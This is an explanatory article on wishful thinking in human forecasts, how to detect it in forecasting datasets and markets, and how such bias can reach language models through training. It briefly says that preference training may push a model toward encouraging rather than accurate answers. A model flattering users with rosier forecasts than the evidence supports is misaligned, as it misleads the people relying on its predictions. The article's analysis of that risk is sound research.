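# Motivated belief in human forecasts, and what language models learn from it

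## What motivated belief is and how forecasts are scored

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because they want it to be true, or because holding it benefits them. Such beliefs appear in forecasts. Suppose a supporter of a candidate for mayor puts the candidate's chance of winning at 70%, while the polls and everything else the supporter knows point to 60%. The supporter posts the 70% on a forecasting site. If a company later trains a language model on the site's forecasts, the model can learn from the extra ten points.

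A language model will not necessarily learn the biases of supporters who forecast the outcome they want. Their forecasts are usually combined with those of people who want other outcomes before they reach the model. Opposite wishes can cancel when a site averages its forecasts, and traders who care only about profit can push a market price back down after supporters have pushed it up. Evidence that individuals are biased is therefore not enough to show that averages or prices are, and a biased price does not prove that any particular model has copied the bias. A model may also lean towards good news because its developers rewarded it for sounding encouraging, even if it learned no bias from supporters.

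In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe motivated beliefs as the result of a usually implicit trade-off between accuracy and desirability. Their examples include confidence in one's own ability, political ideology and religious faith. They argue that the error serves the person's interest, which sometimes means underrating oneself. An athlete who needs a reason to keep training, for example, may put past victories down to luck. Intelligence does not reliably protect against motivated belief. In studies they cite, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy handled neutral questions better than others did, but were more self-serving about climate change and gun control. People also tend to get angry when a motivated belief is challenged, whereas someone who was merely mistaken would welcome the information. A file of probabilities records neither anger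 nor intelligence, so an analyst has only the direction of the error to work with.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the narrower notion of a forecast shifted by how much the forecaster wants the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, use the term only for events that the forecaster does not expect to influence, such as the weather on a wedding day. Someone forecasting their own exam result can study harder, so wanting a good result may also make it more likely. The desire must cause the shift, so the supporter's ten points count as desirability bias only if the same person, with the same information and no stake in the race, would have said 60%. The finding that people expect their favourites to win does not show this, since people may back a candidate because the candidate seems likely to win. Experiments that control what people want have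 given mixed results, and desire can even lower a forecast when people brace for disappointment or fear jinxing the result.

### Errors that look like wishful thinking

Yes-bias is the tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever event a question names, whether the event is good or bad. A forecaster with this bias might give 70% to "Will the candidate win?" and, when asked separately, 50% to "Will the candidate lose?" Two questions like these, about an event and its opposite, form a complement pair. The answers should add up to 100%, but here they add up to 120%. A wishful supporter who answers 70% and 30% does reach 100%, so the sum can reveal yes-bias but miss desirability bias.

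Yes-bias is related to acquiescence bias, which survey researchers have long studied. Braun notes in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) that "Is the weather good?" can draw different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?" Language models have shown yes-bias in forecasting. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), twelve models gave a mean forecast of about 57% over 31 questions, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved yes. In people, a similar effect can be mistaken for wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl recount an experiment in which Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised participants money if a given team won its World Cup match. Participants rated that team's chances higher, but the result was much the same when the researchers offered no money and only singled the team out in the questionnaire.

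Favourite-longshot bias makes unlikely outcomes too expensive and likely ones too cheap, regardless of which outcome traders want. A contract on a candidate with little chance of winning may be worth 4 cents but sell for 8, even to buyers who dislike the candidate. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades on Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if its event happens. Contracts bought for under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and those bought for 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The longshot loss is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero. It also became a gain of 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and each event had equal weight. The bias cannot explain the supporter's 70%, since it would make a 60% favourite look less likely than it is. But among fans of an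 outsider, it could easily be mistaken for wishful thinking.

Extrapolation carries a recent trend too far forward. For example, a neutral observer who sees a candidate climb from 50% to 60% in two weeks might forecast 70% because they expect the climb to continue. Extrapolation and wishful thinking can sometimes explain the same data. Alongside cases of collective denial, Bénabou and Tirole cite Case and Shiller's surveys of homeowners during the housing booms of 1988 and 2003. Nine in ten owners expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years, and on average they expected their own homes to gain 9 to 15 percent a year for a decade. But the owners may have been extrapolating from the boom they were living through, and a tenant hoping for a crash might have given the same answer.

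The last look-alike is a deliberate misstatement, made for money or reputation. A campaign consultant who privately gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning tells donors 70% to keep the money coming. Krizan and Windschitl mention people who promise to finish a task early to make a good impression, and competitors who talk down their own chances to lull an opponent. Misstatement and motivated belief are hard to separate because believing a claim helps a person convince others, which Bénabou and Tirole count among the benefits of believing in oneself. The consultant would bet on the 70% figure only after coming to believe it.

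Real forecasting data rarely show what caused an error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, in which users asked about their own futures ("Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?"). The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes" and is consistent with wishful thinking. But the error appeared even in markets where the person never traded. Other traders may have wanted the person to succeed, but they could also have made the same error without that wish, by treating the stated goal as a plan and not knowing about the person's past failures.

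### Why anyone would hold such a belief

Hope is pleasant immediately, while the harm from being wrong comes later, if at all. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds an economic model on this. In its simplest form, a person lives through two periods. In the first they make a choice, such as how much to invest, and enjoy looking forward to the result; in the second they get the result. Their beliefs are the ones that maximise the average of two quantities: the satisfaction they look forward to, calculated with their own probabilities, and the satisfaction they will really get on average, calculated with the true ones. Optimism raises the first but lowers the second, because the person acts on the belief and takes too much risk.

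For a single yes-or-no event, a stripped-down version of the trade-off is to choose the belief *q* that makes the following as large as possible:

pleasure from the belief − expected cost of acting on it = *h* × *q* − *c* × (*q* − *p*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the evidence supports, *h* measures how much the person enjoys hoping, and *c* measures how much a mistaken belief harms them. The best belief *q* is *p* + *h*/(2*c*), provided that this stays below 100%. If *p* is 0.6, *h* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, the best *q* is 70%. Moving from 60% to 61% adds 0.002 of pleasure and 0.0001 of harm. Moving from 70% to 71% adds the same pleasure but 0.0021 of harm, so the person would be worse off going past 70%.

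The squared term represents Brunnermeier and Parker's central result, that a small bias typically brings a first-order gain and only a second-order loss. Someone who invests slightly more than the ideal amount loses almost nothing, because decisions close to the best one are almost as good. If so, a little optimism is nearly always worth having, and perfectly accurate beliefs would be rare. The formula also implies that optimism grows as *c* shrinks. A fan who will vote the same way whatever the odds, and who bets nothing, has little to restrain their optimism, and a good deal of online commentary comes from people in that position. It is less certain that raising the stakes removes the bias. Krizan and Windschitl report that payments for accuracy have not tended to reduce it in experiments where people guess at cards.

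Brunnermeier and Parker treat this calculation as hard-wired and subconscious, and the people in their model cannot work back from the biased belief to the true probability. Asking the supporter to subtract the wishful part would therefore not help. According to Bénabou and Tirole, people maintain such a belief by avoiding sources that may contain unwelcome news, or by giving good news full weight and bad news less.

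### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast question is settled, the site records the resolved outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The signed error is the forecast probability minus the resolved outcome, so a 70% forecast has a signed error of −0.30 if the event happens and +0.70 if it does not. The average signed error over many questions shows whether a forecaster's probabilities tend to be too high or too low. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

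The table below shows how three invented forecasters answer the same four questions about a town's politics. All three want the same side to win. Each cell gives the forecast, followed by its signed error.

| Question | Do they want it? | Outcome | Even-handed | Wishful | Yes-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will our candidate become mayor? | Yes | 1 | 80% (−0.20) | 96% (−0.04) | 96% (−0.04) |
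| Will our party win the council? | Yes | 0 | 20% (+0.20) | 28% (+0.28) | 28% (+0.28) |
| Will the rival's tax plan pass? | No | 1 | 80% (−0.20) | 72% (−0.28) | 96% (−0.04) |
| Will the rival party gain seats? | No | 0 | 20% (+0.20) | 4% (+0.04) | 28% (+0.28) |
| **Brier score** | | | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Mean signed error, all four** | | | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
| **Mean signed error, wanted** | | | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
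| **Mean signed error, unwanted** | | | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

All three have the same very good Brier score, because squaring removes the sign of each error. The wishful forecaster also has an overall signed error of zero, because they rate welcome events too high and unwelcome events too low, and the two errors cancel. This bias appears only when someone sorts the questions by what the forecaster wanted. Anyone who audits a dataset for desirability bias therefore needs to know which outcome each forecaster wanted.

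Detecting a tilt in forecasts also takes far more than four questions. For events with a 60% chance, luck alone gives each signed error a standard deviation of about 0.49, so it takes roughly a hundred independent questions for a tilt of ten percentage points to be two standard errors from zero.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should occur. Good overall calibration can hide a bias toward welcome outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred welcome events, of which 60 happen, and to each of a hundred unwelcome ones, of which 80 happen. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the sizes of the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies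 but ignores their direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) points out that a model with an error of 5 points on this measure "could be uniformly optimistic, pessimistic, or neither".

Calibration and the Brier score can also rank forecasters differently. A forecaster who says 50% every time, on questions of which half resolve yes, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Their Brier score is a poor 0.25, because the score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covered 1,367 events, most of them sports, the leading models roughly matched the market's Brier score and were better calibrated.

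A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the common choices for event probabilities. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper because someone who believes *p* and reports *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is also better, is not proper, because someone who believes 60% should expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

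A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to lie, as long as no outside payment outweighs it. It doesn't correct a sincere motivated belief, because a supporter who believes their side has a 70% chance expects the best score from reporting 70%. The penalty for this bias is also small. If the true chance is 60%, the same formula gives the supporter an expected score of 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 an unbiased forecaster would get.

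### How a forecast gets into a language model

Developers first train a base model, which only learns to predict how a passage of text continues. Its predictions are good if they match what people wrote. If a candidate's supporters write in a thousand posts that their candidate has a 70% chance of winning, then "70%" is a good guess for the next such post, whoever won the election.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a specialised forecaster. One method is fine-tuning, which continues the same exercise on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of forecasting work from 1,646 questions. It kept only market questions that would resolve later, so that no example could contain an answer found by searching the web. Another method uses human preferences. People compare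 two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions then steer the language model towards answers that people like. People may well pick an encouraging answer over an accurate one.

Preference training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The reward can also be based on how events turn out. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model forecast each event four times. Once the outcome was known, each forecast received a logarithmic score, which depends on the probability it had given to that outcome, and training favoured the forecasts that scored above the average of the four.

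A forecasting model's training target, the quantity it is trained to match, may be a human forecast, a market price or a resolved outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from prices in high-volume prediction markets than from outcomes, which are noisy because an event with a 60% chance still resolves as 1 or 0. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on prices will find it hard to surpass them, and recommends training on outcomes as well. It describes an earlier compromise in which, if the market price was 60% and the outcome was yes, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. If supporters had first pushed that price up to 70%, the correct range would have been 70% to 85%.

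## How to test individual forecasts for wishful thinking

People usually expect the side they support to win. *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (Smith, Windschitl and Crawley, 2026) reports that in a survey the day before the election, 86% of Joe Biden's supporters expected Biden to win and 82% of Donald Trump's expected Trump to win. The same pattern appeared before the 1932 election, when 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted victory for their own candidate.

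In their review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), which recounts the 1932 figures, Krizan and Windschitl warn against treating such figures as proof of desirability bias. The link between preferring a candidate and expecting that candidate to win may instead come from the bandwagon effect, in which people favour whoever seems likely to win, or from the people around them. Someone whose neighbours all back one candidate hears praise that may make them like the candidate, and sees posters that may make them expect a win.

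Experimenters can separate these causes by randomly assigning which outcome each person will want. The wish then can't have come from the person's friends or earlier expectations. Researchers can't randomly assign political loyalties, so for elections they survey undecided people several times and check whether the preference or the expectation changes first.

### Assigning the wish at random

The oldest experiments use cards. In 1951 Marks showed children packs of cards and told them what share of each had pictures. With some packs, drawing a picture won the child a point, and with others it lost one. Before each draw, Marks asked what the child really believed would happen. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953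 and found a much smaller gap. They expected the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment that varied which outcome people wanted and used outcomes they couldn't control. They found 17 reports. In twelve samples, people playing games of chance had to pick the outcome they thought would occur. The pooled odds ratio was 2.26, enough to raise the share of people picking a card from 40% when it is unwelcome to 60% when it is welcome. In nine other samples, people gave a probability or a level of confidence, and the average effect of desire was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations). In five samples with more natural events, such as dart contests, the average effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and results ranged from strong optimism to mild pessimism. Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for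 the bias surprisingly thin. Only the card experiments had produced the same result in several laboratories.

So people seemed to predict the outcome they wanted, even though hope didn't inflate the probabilities they stated. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) ran five experiments to find out why. In older studies, the experimenter knew which card the participant wanted and might have asked the question in a leading way. They first fixed this by having a computer tell participants what each card was worth, on a screen the experimenter couldn't see. For each of 30 ten-card decks, fifteen students predicted which of two marks, such as Y or Z, would be on the card drawn. A correct prediction always earned 25 cents. Separately, drawing one of the marks would win the student a dollar, cost a dollar or change nothing. Students predicted that mark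 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it made no difference and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. The gap was widest in decks with five cards of each kind.

Windschitl and colleagues explain this as biased guessing. People assess the evidence realistically, but when an answer feels arbitrary, they guess in the direction they want. If a deck has five Zs and five Ys, people have to guess. Even with four Zs and six Ys, a person who wants a Z can predict one without feeling foolish, because a Z will come up 40% of the time.

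Two rival explanations are that a wish might make the evidence itself look stronger, or that it might lower the amount of evidence a person needs before making a prediction. Either way, the wish should have at least as much effect on general-knowledge questions, where people have to judge the evidence for themselves. The researchers therefore asked 39 students questions such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, with a dollar to be won or lost on one of the answers. The students chose that answer 58% of the time when it could win them the dollar and 52% when it could lose them the dollar, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias returned in a further experiment with questions that almost nobody could answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. There, students chose the answer 48% of the time when it could win them the dollar and 31% when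 it could lose them the dollar.

The fourth experiment compared picks and probabilities directly. Some students picked a card, and others moved a slider between "was definitely Z" and "was definitely Y". Of those who picked, 72% chose a given mark when it was welcome and 38% when it was unwelcome. The slider averaged 53% for a welcome mark and 48% for an unwelcome one. In the last experiment, students used two sliders, one for a statistical assessment and one for a hunch, and the wish affected only the hunch.

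The slider result doesn't show that probabilities are free of bias. The five-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the group had about two dozen students, and a gap that size would matter to a forecasting company. The task also made it easy to be realistic, because a student who knows that four cards in ten have a Z can report 40%. Someone forecasting an election has no such number to copy.

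Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, therefore used real contests. They led participants to prefer one contestant, then showed them all but the end of a close basketball game or endurance race. Participants who had to predict the winner favoured their preferred contestant more than those who had to judge likelihood. This held even when both groups chose between just two answers, so the slider alone cannot explain the earlier result. People are apparently more willing to answer "Who will win?" with a hunch than "Who is more likely to win?", although the two questions are logically equivalent. The extra bias came from participants who wanted the less likely outcome. Some fans of an underdog will predict that it will win without being willing to call it the more likely winner.

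In a set of real forecasts, questions close to 50% are the best place to look for wishful thinking. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues staged races between toy cars and gave each student a reason to want the blue or the yellow team to win. In some pairs one car looked clearly faster, and in others the two looked alike. Some tracks were smooth, while others had bumps and posts that knocked the cars about unpredictably. Across six studies, which used the car races and a computer-based task, the bias was larger when the competitors were evenly matched, as the biased-guessing account predicts. The account also predicts more bias when chance plays a larger part, but the combined results didn't support that.

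*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) provides the clearest evidence that a wish can change a numerical forecast. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students studied twelve charts of past prices, presented as wheat prices, and predicted the price on a later day. Mayraz made some of them "farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, and the others "bakers", who would earn more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy, calculated with a proper scoring rule. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, the farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers' (standard error £123). The gap was £635 on the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the rest.

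The true difference in belief may be larger than £452, because hedging would narrow the gap. A cautious farmer might predict a low price on purpose, so that the bonus would make up for a poor harvest income. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions; with them included, the gap was £390. If students had instead thought the task hopeless and simply named a number they liked, the least confident should have shown the most bias. They showed less, with a gap of £276 against £628 among the more confident, although that comparison is uncertain.

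Mayraz's students had to interpret an ambiguous chart, which is closer to what forecasters do than reading a proportion off a deck of cards. The size of the effect is harder to apply to forecasts, because the experiment gives no way to convert a gap of £452, just under 4% of the price scale, into percentage points on a question about an election.

### Following real wishes over time

*Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (Krizan, Miller and Johar, 2010) surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the election. Repeated surveys let researchers check whether, among people who start with the same expectation, those who prefer a candidate later become more confident that the candidate will win. They can also check whether expectations shape later preferences. In this group, preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. The effect was stronger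 among people who identified closely with their party, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how popular each participant thought the candidates were.

This is good evidence against the bandwagon explanation, at least for these voters in that month. It is weaker evidence against the influence of the people they spend time with. A student who makes new friends in a campaign group might come to like the candidate within days and start to share the group's confidence a week later. The surveys would then show the preference changing first, even if the friends had caused both changes.

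*Wishful Thinking and Social Influence in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* examines the role of people's surroundings in their forecasts of the same election. More than 19,000 people gave probabilities for the results in individual states. Republicans gave John McCain, their party's candidate, higher chances of winning, so the partisan tilt appeared in probabilities as well as in picks. They were also worse forecasters overall. People living in states where Barack Obama won a larger share of the vote forecast better and showed less wishful thinking. Perhaps a Republican surrounded by Obama voters found it harder to overlook Obama's support. But Obama won, so those surroundings also pointed to the right answer, and a single election can't show whether they would have helped if McCain had won. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012), the published version of the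 study, reports that individual biases also largely cancelled out in the group's average.

Sports provide many more results to check forecasts against. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked fans of American professional football to predict every game of the 17-week 2008 season, and analysed the 386 who answered in at least 14 weeks. In every week, the fans picked their favourite team at least 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for other teams. Over the season, fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite.

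Part of that could be good judgement, since people may support strong teams or know more about their own. Massey and colleagues therefore controlled for the actual result, the point spread (the margin of victory that bookmakers expect), the team's record, its market odds of reaching the championship game, and how much each fan knew about and watched the team. With these controls, the 19 points fell only to 16.

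The researchers also asked half of the fans each week how badly they wanted their favourite team to win. The more they wanted a win, the more often they predicted one. This check is useful because it compares fans of the same team. However, the fans gave this rating after making their prediction, and picking a team may have led them to report wanting it to win more.

The fans' bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks, even though they had seen the result of every prediction. Over the same period, their picks for their own team's games became more closely correlated with the results. A fan can learn to tell the team's easy games from its hard ones and still be too hopeful about both. Anyone selecting forecasters by track record therefore can't take improving accuracy as a sign that wishful thinking has faded.

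### What money, instructions and information change

When nobody is paying for accuracy, a fan may predict a win out of loyalty without believing it. *Is Optimism Real* (Simmons and Massey, 2012) tested this with 770 football fans, each of whom predicted one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest were neutral. Some stood to win a $5 gift certificate for a correct answer, and others $50. Of the fans whose favourite was playing, 81% picked it to win when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, a difference that could easily be chance.

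Many of those fans supported the stronger team and were right to pick it, so fans of the weaker team are more informative about wishful thinking. Their odds of picking the stronger team were about a fifth of a neutral fan's.

Even $50 may not be enough to make loyal fans predict honestly, so Simmons and Massey looked separately at 313 people who seemed to believe their own predictions. These participants gave their pick more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised if it lost than if it won, and said they were extremely motivated to be accurate and genuinely believed it would win. Among them, the odds that a fan of the weaker team would pick the stronger one were still only about a quarter of a neutral participant's. The bias was a little smaller than in the whole sample, which suggests that some of the other fans were just being loyal. This check relies on what people say about themselves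 right after choosing, when they have a reason to defend their choice, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the whole effect as insincere predictions.

Other studies of payment found similar results. In the card experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, the odds ratio was 2.09 when researchers paid for accuracy or told people to be accurate, and 2.31 when they did neither. With so few experiments, the review could have missed a real difference. When Mayraz raised the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5, the estimated gap between farmers and bakers rose from £298 to £645, though the increase may well be due to chance. This is a problem for Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that people balance the pleasure of hope against the losses from error. In the simple formula given earlier, making errors five times as costly cuts the bias to a fifth, and a fall of that size is statistically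 rejected in Mayraz's data. However, all of these sums are small, and nobody has run the experiment with a year's salary at stake.

Giving people better information has a similarly poor record, but the evidence is thin. For a student thesis, *Attempts to Debias Wishful Thinking in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Norris recruited 299 people the day before the vote. Some saw current polls, some saw predictions from five experts, and some saw neither. The share who predicted that their preferred candidate would win was 80% with polls, 77% with experts and 76% with no information. This was a weak test because the polls favoured Hillary Clinton and nearly all of her supporters already expected her to win, so the information gave them no reason to change their answer. Only the 113 people who preferred Trump could have become less hopeful. Those who saw polls or expert predictions predicted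 a Trump win somewhat more often than those who saw neither, but the group was too small to show whether the information had any effect.

Rose and Aspiras reported in 2020 that asking people to see an election through the other side's eyes weakened the link between what they wanted and what they expected. Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with 329 people before the 2020 election, this time paying a dollar for a correct prediction. They found no reduction in wishful thinking, either in whom people picked to win or in the probabilities they gave, and their data rule out an effect even a third as large as the original. The studies also differed in timing, since Smith and colleagues ran theirs a day before the vote and the original took place about a month before. Participants knew that other people's forecasts follow their wishes, but this did not make them correct their own. When Smith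 and colleagues asked one group what a supporter of the other side would predict, 93% of those who preferred Biden said that a Trump supporter would predict a Trump win.

### Testing a dataset

Paying or instructing forecasters is unlikely to remove wishful thinking from their answers. Asking for a probability instead of a pick reduces the bias more. Anyone collecting forecasts should record which outcome each forecaster wants and whether the answer was a pick or a probability.

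Recording a yes-or-no answer as a probability can make an unbiased forecast look biased. Suppose a supporter believes the candidate has a 55% chance and answers "yes" to "Will our candidate win?" If a company stores that answer as 100%, it overstates the supporter's optimism by 45 percentage points. The exact wording is also worth keeping, because people treat "will win" and "is more likely to win" very differently. Bets need a separate label because, as Krizan and Windschitl point out, people may refuse to bet against an outcome they want because they are superstitious or find such a bet dull, whatever they think of the outcome's chances.

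It is best to ask forecasters which outcome they want before they make the forecast, so that the forecast can't influence their answer. Asking first seems to have little effect on the forecast. Massey and colleagues asked only half of the fans in their study, in case the question affected the fans' optimism, and found that it did not.

With this information, an analyst can estimate the bias with a regression, which here means fitting a straight line through the signed errors:

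signed error = *a* + *b* × *D* + noise

*D* is +1 if the forecaster wants the event, −1 if they want it not to happen, and 0 if they don't care. The constant *a* is the average error of someone with no stake, so it includes yes-bias. The slope *b* is how far desire shifts the forecast. Wanted events have an average error of *a* + *b* and unwanted ones *a* − *b*, so the gap between them is 2*b*.

In the invented example below, two people from opposite political camps answer four questions about a town. Each wants two of the events to happen. Signed errors are in brackets.

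| Question | Outcome | Forecast by the person who wants it | Forecast by the person who doesn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will our candidate become mayor? | 1 | 80% (−0.20) | 60% (−0.40) | 20 |
| Will the rival's tax plan pass? | 0 | 60% (+0.60) | 40% (+0.40) | 20 |
| Will the town build our tram line? | 0 | 50% (+0.50) | 40% (+0.40) | 10 |
| Will the rival party gain seats? | 1 | 80% (−0.20) | 50% (−0.50) | 30 |
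| **Average** | 0.5 | 67.5% (+0.175) | 47.5% (−0.025) | 20 |

The constant *a* is the average of +0.175 and −0.025, which is 0.075. The slope *b* is half the difference between them, which is 0.10. Both forecasters therefore lean towards "yes" by 7.5 points, and desire moves each forecast a further 10 points up or down. These two effects nearly cancel for events people don't want, so an analyst who looked only at the averages might wrongly conclude that people are realistic about those events.

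Four questions are far too few to average out the luck in signed errors. Comparing the two sets of errors without matching them by question gives a gap of 20 points with a standard error of about 33, so the example would prove nothing. The gaps within each question vary far less, from 10 to 30 points, and their average has a standard error of about 4. (That figure reflects only the variation between questions. Two people can't show how supporters in general behave.)

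To use this extra precision in a larger dataset, the analyst gives every question its own constant:

forecast = *a*(question) + *b* × *D* + noise

Mayraz estimated the gap between farmers and bakers in essentially this way, with a separate constant for each chart. The outcome no longer appears because it is the same for everyone who answered the question, so subtracting it from all their forecasts would leave *b* unchanged. The analyst can therefore run this test before any question resolves. It works only if people on both sides answered the same questions at about the same time, since later forecasters may have seen more news.

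The two regressions can disagree in an informative way. Suppose some townspeople support the candidate because they have good private reasons to expect a win. Their forecasts will be higher than everyone else's, so the second regression will show a positive *b*. But if their probabilities are well calibrated, their signed errors will average zero, and with enough resolved questions the first regression will show no bias. Neither regression can distinguish a wishful thinker from someone who wrongly expects a win and then comes to support the candidate. That requires an earlier record of what the person wanted.

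Picks need a separate regression, with 1 for a pick of the event and 0 for a pick against it. In the experiment that compared picks with probabilities given on a slider, *b* is about 17 points for picks and 2.5 for probabilities. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the dataset contained.

Standard errors also have to allow for similarities among one person's forecasts. Five hundred forecasts from a single optimist are not five hundred independent pieces of evidence, so Mayraz grouped the errors by participant. In the first regression, forecasts on the same question are also affected by the same chance outcome, so the analyst should group by question as well.

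Many existing datasets don't record what forecasters wanted, so an analyst has to infer it from a declared party or a favourite team. Mistakes in labelling forecasters this way make the bias look smaller than it is. If the two sides are equal in size and one label in ten is wrong at random, a true gap of 20 points between their forecasts will look like 16. If three in ten are wrong, it will look like 8, and an analyst with a small dataset could easily miss it.

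## How to tell whether a crowd estimate or market price carries the bias

Forecasting sites often publish only the average of their members' probabilities, and prediction markets publish only a price. An analyst with only that number can't compare people who want different outcomes. Even knowing whether most of the people behind the number are wishful or realistic wouldn't be enough to determine whether it is biased.

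### Why an average and a price differ

An average gives everyone the same weight, so opposite wishes cancel only if the two camps are the same size. If one camp is larger, the average leans toward what that camp wants, and any one member can do little to correct it. Adding one unbiased person to a group of a hundred removes only about 1% of the error.

A market price depends on the money traders bet. A contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins might sell for 67 cents, which people usually read as a 67% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 60% can bet against the candidate for 33 cents and expect to get back 40 cents on average. Each bet pushes the price down, and the trader expects to gain from betting more until the price reaches 60 cents.

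Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, describe this with a simple model. A trader who believes the probability is *q* buys *λ* × (*q* − *p*) contracts at price *p*, and sells if that number is negative. The factor *λ* (lambda) is larger for traders who commit more money. Every contract that one trader buys, another sells, so all these numbers must add up to zero. Only one price makes that happen:

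price = sum of (*λ* × *q*) ÷ sum of *λ*

The price is therefore also an average of beliefs, weighted by how much money each person commits. Real prices can differ from this formula because traders have limited budgets and dislike risk, so Crane and Strumpf treat the formula only as a benchmark.

They then ask how far an unrepresentative crowd can push the price away from what a representative one would say. To a first approximation, the answer is a product:

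tilt = gap in who takes part × how far beliefs follow identity

Suppose supporters make up 50% of a town but 90% of its traders, a gap of 40 percentage points. If supporters and opponents give probabilities 20 points apart, the tilt is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. If either gap is zero, there is no tilt, so a crowd made up entirely of supporters still gives an unbiased price if their support doesn't affect their forecasts. Both gaps are weighted by people for an average and by dollars for a price.

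In the invented example below, a hundred people from the town bet on whether a candidate for mayor will win. The true chance is 60%. Among casual traders, supporters say 70% and opponents say 50%. Heavy traders on both sides say 60%.

| Group | People | Supporters among them | Stake per person | Average belief | Share of people | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90 | 81 | $10 | 68% | 90% | 10% |
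| Heavy | 10 | 9 | $810 | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| **Everyone, by heads** | | | | **67.2%** | | |
| **Everyone, by dollars** | | | | **60.8%** | | |

The same crowd has a tilt of 7.2 points when every person counts equally and 0.8 points when people are weighted by the dollars they bet. Supporters are overrepresented by 40 points either way, but the average gap between supporters and opponents is 18 points across all people (90% of 20) and only 2 points across all dollars (10% of 20). Each tilt is 40% of the corresponding gap.

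This advantage can disappear if the rules or the traders change. If the exchange limits everyone to $10, each person's belief counts equally and the price rises to 67.2 cents. If a rich supporter who believes 70% joins and stakes $9,000, as much as everyone else combined, the price becomes 65.4 cents. A forecasting site that publishes the median instead of the mean would do even worse here. It would report 70%, because 81 of the hundred people say 70%.

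### Evidence that prices filter wishes out

The idea that a few traders can correct a biased crowd owes much to the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. *Wishes, expectations and actions* (Forsythe, Rietz and Ross, 1999) reviews its early election markets. In 1988, 192 people traded contracts on George Bush and Michael Dukakis that paid a dollar times the candidate's share of the vote. On an average active day, Bush supporters bought 1.1 more Bush contracts than they sold, while Dukakis supporters sold 1.6 more than they bought. Traders' preferences also affected how they interpreted the news. After the first debate, 48% of Bush supporters thought Bush had won, compared with 5% of Dukakis supporters, and traders moved their money towards whoever they thought had won.

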